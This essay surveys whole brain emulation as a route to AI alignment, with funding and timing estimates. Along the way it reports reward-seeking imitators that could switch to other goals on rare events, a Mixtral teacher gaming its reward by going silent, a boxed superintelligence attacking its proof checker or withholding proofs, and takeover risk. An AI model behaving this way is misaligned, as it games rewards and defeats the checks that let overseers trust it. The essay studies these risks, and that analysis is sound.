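If Δ were 20, the second explanation would be about a million times less likely than the first. An imitator left to itself would hardly ever act on it, but a program that seeks reward could choose to, by switching to maximising U when E happened. The total penalty would be at most about 20 bits, however long the program went on behaving in a way the lawyer never would.

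More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare it to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. It played a teacher talking to a student, and it earned more reward the more positive the student's replies were. The researchers limited how far the teacher could stray from Mixtral's original predictions over a whole conversation. With the looser of two limits, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program rated its empty replies as neutral, which was better than risking a negative one. The first few silences accounted for most of the departure from Mixtral's original predictions, because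 after them the original model also predicted silence.

With the tighter limit, the teacher could adopt behaviour that had about a 1 in 22,000 chance under the original model. The teacher still fell silent much of the time. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just said "I didn't want to bother you". Another language model compared conversations and chose the original teacher over the one with the looser limit 89 per cent of the time.

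A silent teacher is not a catastrophe, and Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to show the full problem. But the result matters for any plan to make an imitation of a person more capable by rewarding it. A superintelligence would have to be trustworthy in situations that no human has been in, where an imitator's predictions of what the person would do are least reliable.

They suggest an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it. Suppose the probability that the lawyer would sign an unusual order is 30, 20 and 0 per cent under three models, and that she would otherwise refuse. The imitator never signs, refuses 70 per cent of the time, and asks her the other 30 per cent of the time.

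This idea comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their results apply even where the world does not reset after a mistake, such as signing the wrong order. They proved that requests for help become rare over time. However, nobody knows how to run such an imitator on a real computer, or even how to approximate it well. It also needs the original person to be available, and she may not know what she would do either, for example if she had to govern a continent.

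### What "complete" means

If all these problems were solved and Wyeth's method produced a faithful emulation, some people would call emulation "alignment-complete". The term is based on an idea from computer science.

One problem reduces to another if a method for solving the second can be used to solve the first. For example, suppose someone wants to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. This problem reduces to a logic puzzle, because they can write the requirements as logical conditions, such as "France is red, green or blue" and "France and Spain are not both red", and give them to a program that solves logic puzzles. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP, a large class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and every other problem in NP reduces to it.

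The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo adapted the idea to artificial intelligence. *AI-Complete*, by Alex_Altair and Costanza R, defines a problem as AI-complete if solving it is equivalent to creating AGI. Such labels are guesses, and some now look wrong. People often gave machine translation as an example, but programs became good at it long before they could do most other human work.

*Fai-Complete*, by Alex_Altair, Costanza R and Kaj_Sotala, applies the same idea to Friendly AI, an older name for aligned AI. It reports an argument from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that any safe superintelligence would be as hard to design as Friendly AI. On this argument, even a machine that only answered questions would have to be able to answer "What should I do?"

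"Alignment-complete" has no agreed definition. Applied to emulation, the term is most useful as a name for the claim that alignment reduces to emulation, so anyone who solved emulation would also have solved alignment. Wyeth makes a more general claim in the other direction, that solving alignment requires something that amounts to emulation. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, solving emulation could be enough to solve alignment even if there were other ways to solve it.

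In computer science, a reduction must also convert one problem into the other quickly. Having emulated researchers work on alignment for a century would not count as a reduction in any interesting sense, because by the same standard every unsolved problem in mathematics would reduce to hiring mathematicians.

### Wyeth's four claims

Wyeth divides the question into sufficiency and necessity, and gives a weak and a strong version of each:

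- Weak upload sufficiency: a typical emulation would care about the person it was copied from, if only slightly.
- Strong upload sufficiency: it is possible to obtain near-perfect alignment between an original and her emulation. The emulation could even act purely as her agent, serving the desires she had before the upload.
- Weak upload necessity: for a typical person, it is very difficult in practice to build a smarter agent that is aligned with her and does not have an emulation of her at its core, explicitly or implicitly.
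- Strong upload necessity: it is impossible to build a perfectly aligned successor that is not an emulation.

Wyeth is confident that weak sufficiency holds, and thinks strong sufficiency is approximately true of some people but not others. Wyeth also thinks strong necessity has a "decent chance" of holding for nearly everyone.

The names are slightly misleading, because the strong claims do not imply the weak ones. Near-perfect alignment could be possible for a few unusually devoted people even if most emulations cared nothing for their originals. Similarly, a perfect successor might have to be an emulation even if an ordinary program could be 99 per cent as good. Most people would happily accept that program, so weak necessity matters more in practice.

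### Aligned with whom?

Neither version of sufficiency mentions anyone except the original. Wyeth expects an emulation that had gained control of the world to protect its original and improve her life, but a dictator's emulation could do the same for the dictator.

Wyeth replies that there is no such thing as "human values" for an AI to be aligned with, only the values of particular people. One commenter suggests training a single network to emulate the whole of humanity, so that it would learn what people want in common. Wyeth answers that a simulation of everybody would not want anything by itself. Somebody would have to add a method of combining people's wishes, such as a vote, and the result would depend heavily on the method. Wyeth would prefer to give each person an aligned AI and "let them work it out".

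That is a reasonable objection to the commenter's plan, but making it means conceding that emulation would not solve alignment with humanity. People would still have to work that out, and emulations that disagreed could settle it by fighting.

An emulation might also be misaligned with the person it copies. Suppose a woman wants to grow old with her husband. A faithful copy of her wants this too, but there is only one husband. Philosophers call such desires indexical, because what they refer to depends on who has them. A more faithful copy will want the same things for itself more strongly.

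Wyeth expects no such trouble, and would care about an emulated Wyeth about as much as any other future Wyeth. Someone who mainly wants a theorem proved or a disease cured should not mind which copy does it. But in the comments, Wei Dai asked about people who want power for themselves and would not be satisfied if a copy had it. Wyeth admits that "no law of nature forces you to cooperate with your emulation".

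### Using an emulation to define a goal

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Paul Christiano (2012) described a way to use an emulated person without running her. He built on Bostrom's idea that programmers could describe a process for discovering good values instead of writing the values down. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains that this idea is appealing because people don't want an AI to lock in their present values when they may learn better ones.

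The programmers would record how one person responds to many different inputs, and define her as the simplest program that fits the record. They would then imagine giving this program a comfortable place to live, an extremely powerful computer and as much time as it wanted to think. At the end, the program would say how good each possible future is. The AI's goal would be to bring about futures that the program would rate highly.

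The AI would not have to run this process, which could take far too long to compute. People know that 7 multiplied by itself a thousand times is odd without working out the product. Similarly, the AI could be confident that the imagined person would object to poisoning a city long before it could predict everything else she would say.

This proposal tries to reduce alignment to emulation, but it would give the programmers only a precise goal, and they would still have to build an AI that pursued it. Christiano did not think it was an adequate solution, but he believed it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to something terrible.

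In *formalizing value extrapolation*, a 2012 LessWrong discussion, one reader welcomed the idea as a promising approach but worried that the person might not be intelligent enough for it to work. Another thought it superficial to hand the problem to an army of imaginary emulations when people could try to solve it themselves.

The construction also depends on the simplest program being a person. In 2016 Christiano suggested that it might be something stranger, such as a simulated civilisation that reproduces her behaviour until it sees a chance to influence the real world. Cohen and Hutter reply that this explanation has to describe both the civilisation and how it came to pick out her behaviour, so describing her world directly should be simpler. Even if they are right, a program could match everything she had done and still go wrong during a thousand years alone with a computer.

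### Can anything else be aligned with a person?

Wyeth's argument that alignment requires emulation begins with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In this setup, a person and an AI pursue the same goal, but only the person knows what it is, so the AI has to infer it from what she does. The AI doesn't need to know how she bends her wrist when she flosses, but Wyeth expects that to serve her well in every kind of situation, it would need an ever more detailed model of her, until the model was an emulation.

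One commenter objected that any powerful AI would build a good model of the people around it, whether or not it was aligned with them. A fraudster, for example, studies his victims. Wyeth replied that an aligned AI would have to use the model to make its decisions, not merely have one.

There are some obvious counterexamples, because people already look after one another without being copies:

- Altruists help strangers. Wyeth answers that they rarely care about others as much as those people care about themselves. A completely selfless altruist might be a real exception, but even two of these would probably build slightly different ideal worlds.
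- Parents love their children. Wyeth thinks that parents partly create the agreement by teaching children to share their values. An AI that reshaped people until they approved of it would not be aligned with them in the way anyone hoped.
- Friends often want the best for each other. Wyeth takes this as evidence for necessity, since close friends can imagine each other's thoughts in great detail.

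Wyeth's answers show that none of these people is perfectly aligned with another, which supports strong necessity. They give less support to weak necessity. A good friend can predict your opinion of a film but could not reproduce your childhood memories or do your job, so the friend's model of you is far from an emulation. Many people would still trust such a friend with their house keys, children and savings. They could not safely let the friend make every decision for them for the rest of their lives, though, and that might require a much better model.

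Some systems could be useful without information about anybody's values. Wyeth describes a superintelligence locked in a box that receives mathematical statements and returns proofs, which a separate program checks. Mathematicians already use AI and proof checkers in this way. Wyeth accepts this as a counterexample but expects it to matter little in practice. The superintelligence might attack the checker or selectively withhold proofs to mislead people. It would also help little with questions such as how to end a war, because no program can check the answer.

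Wyeth would like to see a theorem that settles whether alignment reduces to emulation. It would resemble the good regulator theorem of 1970, in which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby showed that, under certain conditions, the simplest of the best possible controllers of a system must be a model of it. Nobody has proved that an aligned agent must contain a model of the person it serves, though Wyeth mentions unpublished work by Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein in this direction. Such a theorem might prove less than Wyeth wants, because the required model could be much cruder than an emulation, just as a thermostat can keep a house warm with an extremely crude model of it.

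### Are a person's values settled enough to copy?

Dai asked Wyeth why only an emulation could be perfectly aligned, and suspected that the answer lay in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. Most people have conflicting wishes and vague moral feelings instead of a consistent set of preferences. Someone may want to be generous and also want to keep her money. Dai described two possibilities:

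- There are facts about the right way to turn such feelings into consistent preferences. An AI that knew these facts could work out what she should want without emulating her.
- There are no such facts. Her real values are whatever she would decide on after thinking for long enough, so somebody has to run her mind to find out.

Under the second view, emulation might be the only way to build a perfectly aligned successor. Dai pointed out that under the first view, an emulation might be the wrong choice, because the emulated person might never discover the correct method, or might not care to look for it, while another kind of AI could find it.

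Wyeth thinks the second view is basically right, and that a person's values may be about as complicated as her whole mind. Dai asked whether anyone should rely on that assumption when philosophers disagree about it and are unlikely to agree soon. Wyeth answered that the plan does not depend on it. If there is a correct method, some of the emulations may find it, or they may build an AI that can. They would have plenty of time once the immediate danger had passed.

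This is a good defence of using emulation to gain time, but it leaves the emulations to do the hardest part of alignment, which is discovering what they ought to want.

A further difficulty for Wyeth's own view is that a person's values may not always end up the same. Wyeth is not sure that they do, and guesses that the result depends on the person's surroundings. Suppose two copies of the same woman spend fifty subjective years thinking, one among artists and the other among engineers, and come to want incompatible things. Each is what she would have become in those surroundings, so it is unclear which copy is aligned with her.

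Emulation would at least let researchers find out how often this happens. They could start twenty copies from the same saved state, give them different books and companions, and ask them the same questions fifty subjective years later. It would be reasonable to treat any answer that all twenty gave as what the woman really wanted. If they disagreed on a question, even a perfect copy of her on the day of the recording would not have contained an answer to it.

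## An emulation programme started now, with or without a halt to AI

A government or donor who saw emulation as protection against AI would have to fund it now, when no laboratory has faithfully emulated even a worm, and long before anyone could run multiple copies of a person to find out what that person really wants. The funding would help only if emulation arrived before dangerous AI, or if governments held AI back until emulation was ready. The research might also speed up the development of dangerous AI.

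### When a human emulation could be ready

Max Schons has given one of the few recent estimates with both dates and costs. If researchers first emulate a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fly's, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. But Schons says the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years, possibly until the 2090s. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports a median prediction of 2064 from Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap.

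Even these dates may be too early for an emulation that would help with AI. According to djbinder, Schons seems to have in mind a frozen emulation of a generic brain. A copy of a chosen person that could learn would presumably take longer.

AI is moving much faster. Paul Christiano told the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). If Christiano is right about the timing, emulations in the late 2040s would come nearly twenty years too late. djbinder wrote in April 2026 that AGI would probably arrive within five to ten years, which still leaves a gap of a decade or more. davidad hoped for emulations before 2040, which would narrow the gap, but that assumed unlimited funding.

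Fewer than 500 people work specifically on brain emulation, and djbinder guesses that they share a few tens of millions of dollars a year. A billion dollars would be 10 to 50 times the field's annual budget. But a field this small can't spend that much well quickly, because new laboratories take years to build and new scientists take years to train. djbinder expects extra money to achieve basically nothing if AGI is less than five years away.

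It is also hard to know what to fund. The most valuable project would be to find the slow learning rules, but almost nobody works on them, and it may take near-human AI to make much progress. A complete map of a mouse brain is a safer investment, but if the rules turned out to depend on a protein that researchers had not stained, they would have to map another mouse brain.

### The wait after general AI

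Schons doubts that having AI do the research would speed it up as much as people expect, because the work has dozens of steps that depend on one another, and many of them involve handling tissue. djbinder considers a more extreme case, in which a superintelligence does all the thinking and only the physical work takes time. Even then, a human emulation would probably take a year or so.

| Stage | Time | What limits the speed |
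|---|---|---|
| Finding the learning rules | 3–12 months | Neurons grown in a dish need 1–3 months to mature, and one batch has to check the results of another |
| Testing on mice | 2–4 months | Each attempt means scanning a brain, running it and comparing its behaviour with a real mouse's |
| Scanning a human | 2–4 months | The chemistry alone takes several weeks |

If each stage had to finish before the next began, the total would be 7 to 20 months. djbinder's most optimistic figure is about six months, which requires about $10 billion of equipment and nearly everything working the first time. More than a year is more likely.

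AI would help most with the parts that only involve processing information. When researchers mapped one cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the software's mistakes. For a whole brain, that would come to 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working for a year. A good enough AI could make these corrections for a few million dollars. But scanning a brain would still take 16,000 microscope-years, so finishing in three months would require 64,000 microscopes. The world makes a few hundred suitable ones a year, so somebody would have to build more factories first.

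The learning rules might be the slowest part, because nobody knows how many experiments they require. In each experiment, technicians would stimulate a neuron, wait, then preserve it and see how it had changed. Preserving the neuron kills it, so each experiment would show only one moment. djbinder estimates that a million experiments would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. A superintelligence could simulate the chemistry instead, but with present methods one simulated experiment would cost between $20,000 and $2 million, compared with $30 to $100 for a real one. The superintelligence might find much cheaper methods, but it would probably still need to grow at least one batch of real neurons to check the simulations.

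A careful team would take longer. It might want to test the method on monkeys, and it would need to watch an emulated animal for months to see whether its habits developed normally. Hurrying would be a mistake, because a scan destroys the brain. If the team discovered afterwards that it had missed an important molecule, the volunteer would be dead and the emulation would not work.

djbinder thinks AI progress is unlikely to stall just when AI becomes able to build emulations. If progress continued, much stronger AI would exist a year after the first general AI, and the emulation would arrive too late to influence how anyone built that AI.

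### MIRI's plan for a halt

The obvious way to give emulation more time is to stop AI development. MIRI has advocated this since 2024, when it announced that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed quickly enough to prevent human extinction and turned most of its effort to persuading governments to agree on a halt. Soares has proposed that researchers give up trying to build AGI from scratch and work on emulation or other ways of enhancing people instead.

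The halt would have to be long. Yudkowsky has written that he no longer expects civilisation as it stands to solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because its institutions cannot tell real progress from bogus. Smarter people might be able to fix this inability to judge progress, but more time would not.

MIRI does not plan to build an emulation itself. In the discussion of its 2024 strategy, someone asked why it was not investing heavily in enhancement and emulation. Another commenter, apparently a member of its staff, replied that MIRI would more likely encourage others to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the call for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and also suggested making people more intelligent as a way forward.

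The book's version of a halt would make emulation harder, because it would forbid anyone to keep more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. An emulation needs about 20,000 chips of roughly that kind, or 2,500 times the limit. Governments would have to license the project and send inspectors to make sure that the chips were running a person rather than training an AI. Governments would also have to allow the software that traces neurons through the scans, or the 150 million people would have to do it by hand.

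Some of MIRI's critics would instead use the time to work on alignment. One pointed out that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, and that physicists had also seemed stuck in the decades before Einstein. On that view, ten years of work by new people might be enough. Wei Dai thinks MIRI was once overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly and is now probably overconfident that nobody can. Dai still favours a pause, and estimates about a 50% chance of disaster from failed alignment and about a 50% chance of disaster even if alignment succeeds.

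Biological enhancement is the main rival to emulation among people who agree with MIRI. One commenter claimed geneticists already know enough gene variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points. Another thought any such method would take decades or generations. The two technologies might well be ready at about the same time, since a child born in 2028 would be twenty in 2048. That child could also quit, which an emulation running on someone else's server could not do.

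But emulation has the practical advantage that progress is easier to check. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* noted that ordinary scientists could tell whether they were making progress by running a battery of tests on an emulated mouse. Embryo editing takes years to produce its first results, and alignment researchers may never be sure they are making progress.

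### How much an earlier emulation would help during a halt

In the April memo, djbinder used a simple model to estimate what early research would be worth if governments did agree on a halt. If the halt collapses at a constant rate h per month, the chance that it is still in force after t months is e^(−ht).

Now suppose that research done beforehand allows the emulation to arrive in month T instead of month T + Δ. This makes a difference only if the halt survives until month T and collapses before month T + Δ. The chance of that is

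e^(−hT) − e^(−h(T+Δ)) = e^(−hT)(1 − e^(−hΔ)) ≈ hΔe^(−hT)

The approximation is good when Δ is short compared with how long the halt is likely to last. If h is very small, the result is close to zero because the halt would have lasted long enough anyway. If h is very large, the result is also close to zero because the halt would have collapsed before either date. Speed matters most somewhere in between. To find where, set the derivative with respect to h to zero:

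Δe^(−hT)(1 − hT) = 0, so h = 1/T

Early research is therefore most useful when the halt's expected length equals the time it takes to build the emulation. Putting h = 1/T back into the formula gives a maximum of

Δ / (eT)

djbinder takes T to be 12 months and Δ to be 0.3 months, or about nine days. The maximum is then 0.3 / (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9 per cent. As the halt is unlikely to be exactly that fragile, djbinder settles on 0.3 per cent. That would fit a halt with an expected length of a little over seven years, or one of about three and a half months.

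djbinder estimates that an extra $100 million would bring emulation forward by nine days. If AGI is five years away, the whole field might spend $250 million before then and bring emulation forward by one month. The extra $100 million would be about 30 per cent of the new total, so djbinder credits it with 0.3 months. If AGI is ten years away, the field would save two months, but the $100 million would be only 15 per cent of the total, so its share would again be 0.3 months. If AGI is twenty years away, that share falls to 0.1 months. djbinder expects the field as a whole to save so little time because a general AI would redo most of its work, faster and better.

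### What a hundred million dollars would buy

To get from there to the value of the money, djbinder makes three more guesses. There is a 10 per cent chance that emulations would be useful for safety at all, in ways that cheaper methods could not match. If they would be, there is a 10 per cent chance that the world could agree on a halt. And in such a world, having emulations before the halt collapsed would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Multiplying everything together gives

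0.1 × 0.1 × 0.003 × 0.1 = 0.000003

or three in a million. djbinder concludes that the investment is probably not worthwhile compared with other ways of reducing the risk. Smaller sums do better, because the first few million dollars would save more time per dollar. By the same method, $10 million would be five times as cost-effective and might be worth spending, while $1 billion would be about six times less cost-effective.

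If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive today, three in a million amounts to 24,000 expected lives saved, at a cost of about $4,200 each. That is close to what the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates for the best global health programmes. So three in a million is low mainly by the standards of people who think other work on AI would save far more lives.

The result is a product of the guesses, so doubling any one of them doubles it, but some guesses have more room to be wrong than others. Even the best possible rate of collapse for the halt would only triple the answer. Being certain that emulations would be useful would multiply it by ten, and thinking a halt as likely as not would multiply it by five. All three changes together would raise the answer to about 450 in a million.

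The 12-month figure matters even more, because it depends on a general AI already existing and doing the research. MIRI wants a halt before anyone builds one. In that case nothing would make today's research obsolete, but the emulation might take twenty years instead of one. Suppose governments start a full programme now rather than in two years, so that it delivers in year 20 instead of year 22. If the halt's expected length is twenty years, the earlier start has about a 3.5 per cent chance of making the difference, nearly four times djbinder's maximum. If the expected length is five years, the chance drops to about 0.6 per cent, because the halt would probably end long before either date. Such a programme would cost billions of dollars, not $100 million.

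Another simplification makes the estimate too high. The model counts an emulation as a full success even if it arrives the day before the halt collapses, but the emulation would need time to do something useful. If it needed a year, the halt would have to last 24 months instead of 12, which would halve the maximum to about 0.5 per cent.

A programme could also affect how long the halt lasts. Governments may find it easier to keep a ban that is supposed to end when something is ready than one with no end in sight. If a credible emulation programme raised a halt's expected length from 12 months to 13, the chance that the halt survives its first 12 months would rise from 36.8 to 39.7 per cent. This gain is three times the most that nine days' progress could achieve. But the programme might shorten the halt if people came to see it as an excuse for one country to keep 20,000 chips.

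### Partial brain emulations

All these estimates assume that research into emulation is at worst a waste of money. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, apparently by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, argues that it would do harm long before it succeeded. Scientists have to develop partial emulations before they can reach a whole one. Benson-Tilsen uses "partial emulation" broadly, to include an accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron and the methods and knowledge needed to build one.

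If a team worked out what determines which experiences synapses in the cortex store, it would still be far from copying anyone, because it would have no scan of a whole human brain and would not understand the hormones or the brain's emotional systems. An AI company could use the discovery the following week, because it would only need its AI to learn faster, whether or not the resulting mind resembled a person.

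Benson-Tilsen thinks that solving nearly all of the problem would be wonderful, but that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of it would be quite bad. If a project were equally likely to stall at any point, it would be 18 times as likely to end in the harmful range as in the top 5 per cent. Real projects probably stall early more often than this assumes, so most would achieve too little to do harm or good.

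AI companies are good at using other people's ideas. Training on human feedback is probably the best-known example. Christiano and others developed it partly to make AI safer, and it helped turn language models into successful products. Some people are already looking for ideas in the brain. Benson-Tilsen mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist has talked about collecting data to help discover the brain's "core algorithm".

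Filling gaps in the model with machine learning makes the problem worse, because it is much easier to measure whether a model solves puzzles than whether it is still the same person. The result might behave like the original for 30 seconds and then drift as the trained parts came to dominate its behaviour. The team would have shown AI companies how to combine pieces of a brain with ordinary training, and would have made little progress on safety.

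Secrecy would help only if it lasted for the whole project. A human emulation might take decades and thousands of people, some of whom would leave for better-paid jobs in AI. The Manhattan Project lasted only a few years under wartime security, and Soviet spies still obtained the design of the bomb. Even if no technical details leaked, outsiders who heard of a success would know it was worth trying to reproduce.

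Benson-Tilsen allows some exceptions. For example, if Flourish or another company had found the brain's learning algorithm but not yet built a dangerous AI with it, an emulation project would reveal little new. Racing to finish a human emulation might then be worth trying.

The argument also depends on how late the benefits arrive. If an emulation that worked for only a few hours were already very useful, a project would not have to get 95 per cent of the way. One participant in the discussion of the essay imagined many short-lived copies passing pieces of a problem to one another. Benson-Tilsen was quite sceptical that this would work with copies that lasted two minutes, or even thirty, but found it plausible at five or ten hours and thought a month would probably be enough. However, an emulation that stayed faithful for a month would need most of the slow learning rules, the part that AI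 companies would most like to have.

### Mapping the brain without copying it

Steven Byrnes accepts that a project on course to emulate a human would discover dangerous things along the way. But he thinks one part of the work, mapping the brain's connections, would help alignment much more than it would help AI companies.

Byrnes divides the brain into two kinds of systems. The cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, and someone who understood it could probably build a powerful AI. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain most of what he calls the Steering Subsystem, which produces innate drives such as hunger, loneliness and perhaps compassion. It consists of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own function. If people can be kind because of how these circuits work, engineers might be able to give an AI something similar.

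Scientists now describe about ten of those groups a year in detail. At that rate, describing a few thousand would take a few hundred years. A map of all the connections would show which groups to study first, though it would not explain what each one does.

The same map would also cover the cortex, which worries Benson-Tilsen. Byrnes answers that the cortex repeats similar patterns throughout, so small laboratories can study a tiny piece of it and have done so for years. Detailed maps of small pieces of mouse cortex already exist, as do lists of the genes its cells use. Anyone hoping to copy the cortex's algorithm already has plenty of data, and a bigger map would add little.

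Byrnes also doesn't worry much about somebody copying the cortex and running it without understanding it. He compares this to simulating a computer chip transistor by transistor, and says the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 video game Pong that way at normal speed. If he is right, copying without understanding is a poor way to emulate a person as well as to build an AI.

Benson-Tilsen was not persuaded, mostly because of the record of such arguments. Many researchers have said that their work would speed up AI a little and alignment a lot, and grantmakers have often been unable to tell who was right. Benson-Tilsen compared this to buying a used car. Even if there is a good one on the lot, a buyer who can't tell which it is should go somewhere else. Byrnes thought this an overreaction, and said that speeding up AI should count heavily against a project but shouldn't rule it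 out regardless of the benefits.

It is a fair reply, and Byrnes at least has a specific reason to think his project is different. A company building an AI does not need to know how loneliness works, so nobody will discover it by accident on the way to AGI. But he does not imagine a basic human map until about 2040, or 2050 if money is short, followed by years of analysis. The map would be useless if Christiano's warning came true.

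### How much the research would speed up AI

djbinder's memo also estimates the harm, and finds very little. Neuroscience has contributed surprisingly few ideas to modern AI. The original idea of a neural network came from the brain, and so, in part, did a type of network that became important for recognising images. Most of the later advances, including the design behind today's language models, came from engineering and mathematics. djbinder guesses that neuroscience now accounts for about 3 per cent of AI progress. A grant of $100 million would be about 7 per cent of what the world spends each year on the relevant kind of neuroscience. Multiplying these gives

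0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

so the grant would bring AGI forward by roughly a day. With more pessimistic guesses, it would be about four days.

This does not really contradict Benson-Tilsen, who agrees that few ideas have passed from brains to AI so far. He attributes this to neuroscience not having got very far yet, and thinks a project close to success would be different. A past average is little guide to a rare breakthrough. If a grant had a 1 per cent chance of revealing something that brought AGI forward by five years, the expected acceleration would be 18 days, not one. But a funder who believes that $100 million could achieve this should also expect it to do more for emulation than djbinder expects.

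djbinder calls a delay or gain of one day in AI essentially negligible. But the benefit is tiny too, and the two are worth comparing. Suppose that ten years of work on alignment and regulation would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, spread evenly over the period. Each day would then be worth about 27 in a million, and losing 0.8 of a day would cost about 22 in a million. That is seven times the three in a million that the same grant is supposed to gain by bringing emulation closer. The two would balance if ten years of preparation reduced the risk by only about 1.4 percentage points.

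The nine days saved on emulation matter only in the 1 per cent of cases where emulations are useful and governments agree on a halt, but the lost day matters wherever AI development continues. A funder who accepted these figures would wait for a halt before spending much on emulation, or choose work that AI companies could not use. A halt would reduce the harm but not remove it, because inspectors can count chips but can't stop people from reading a paper about how synapses learn. Anything published during the halt would also remain available after it ended.
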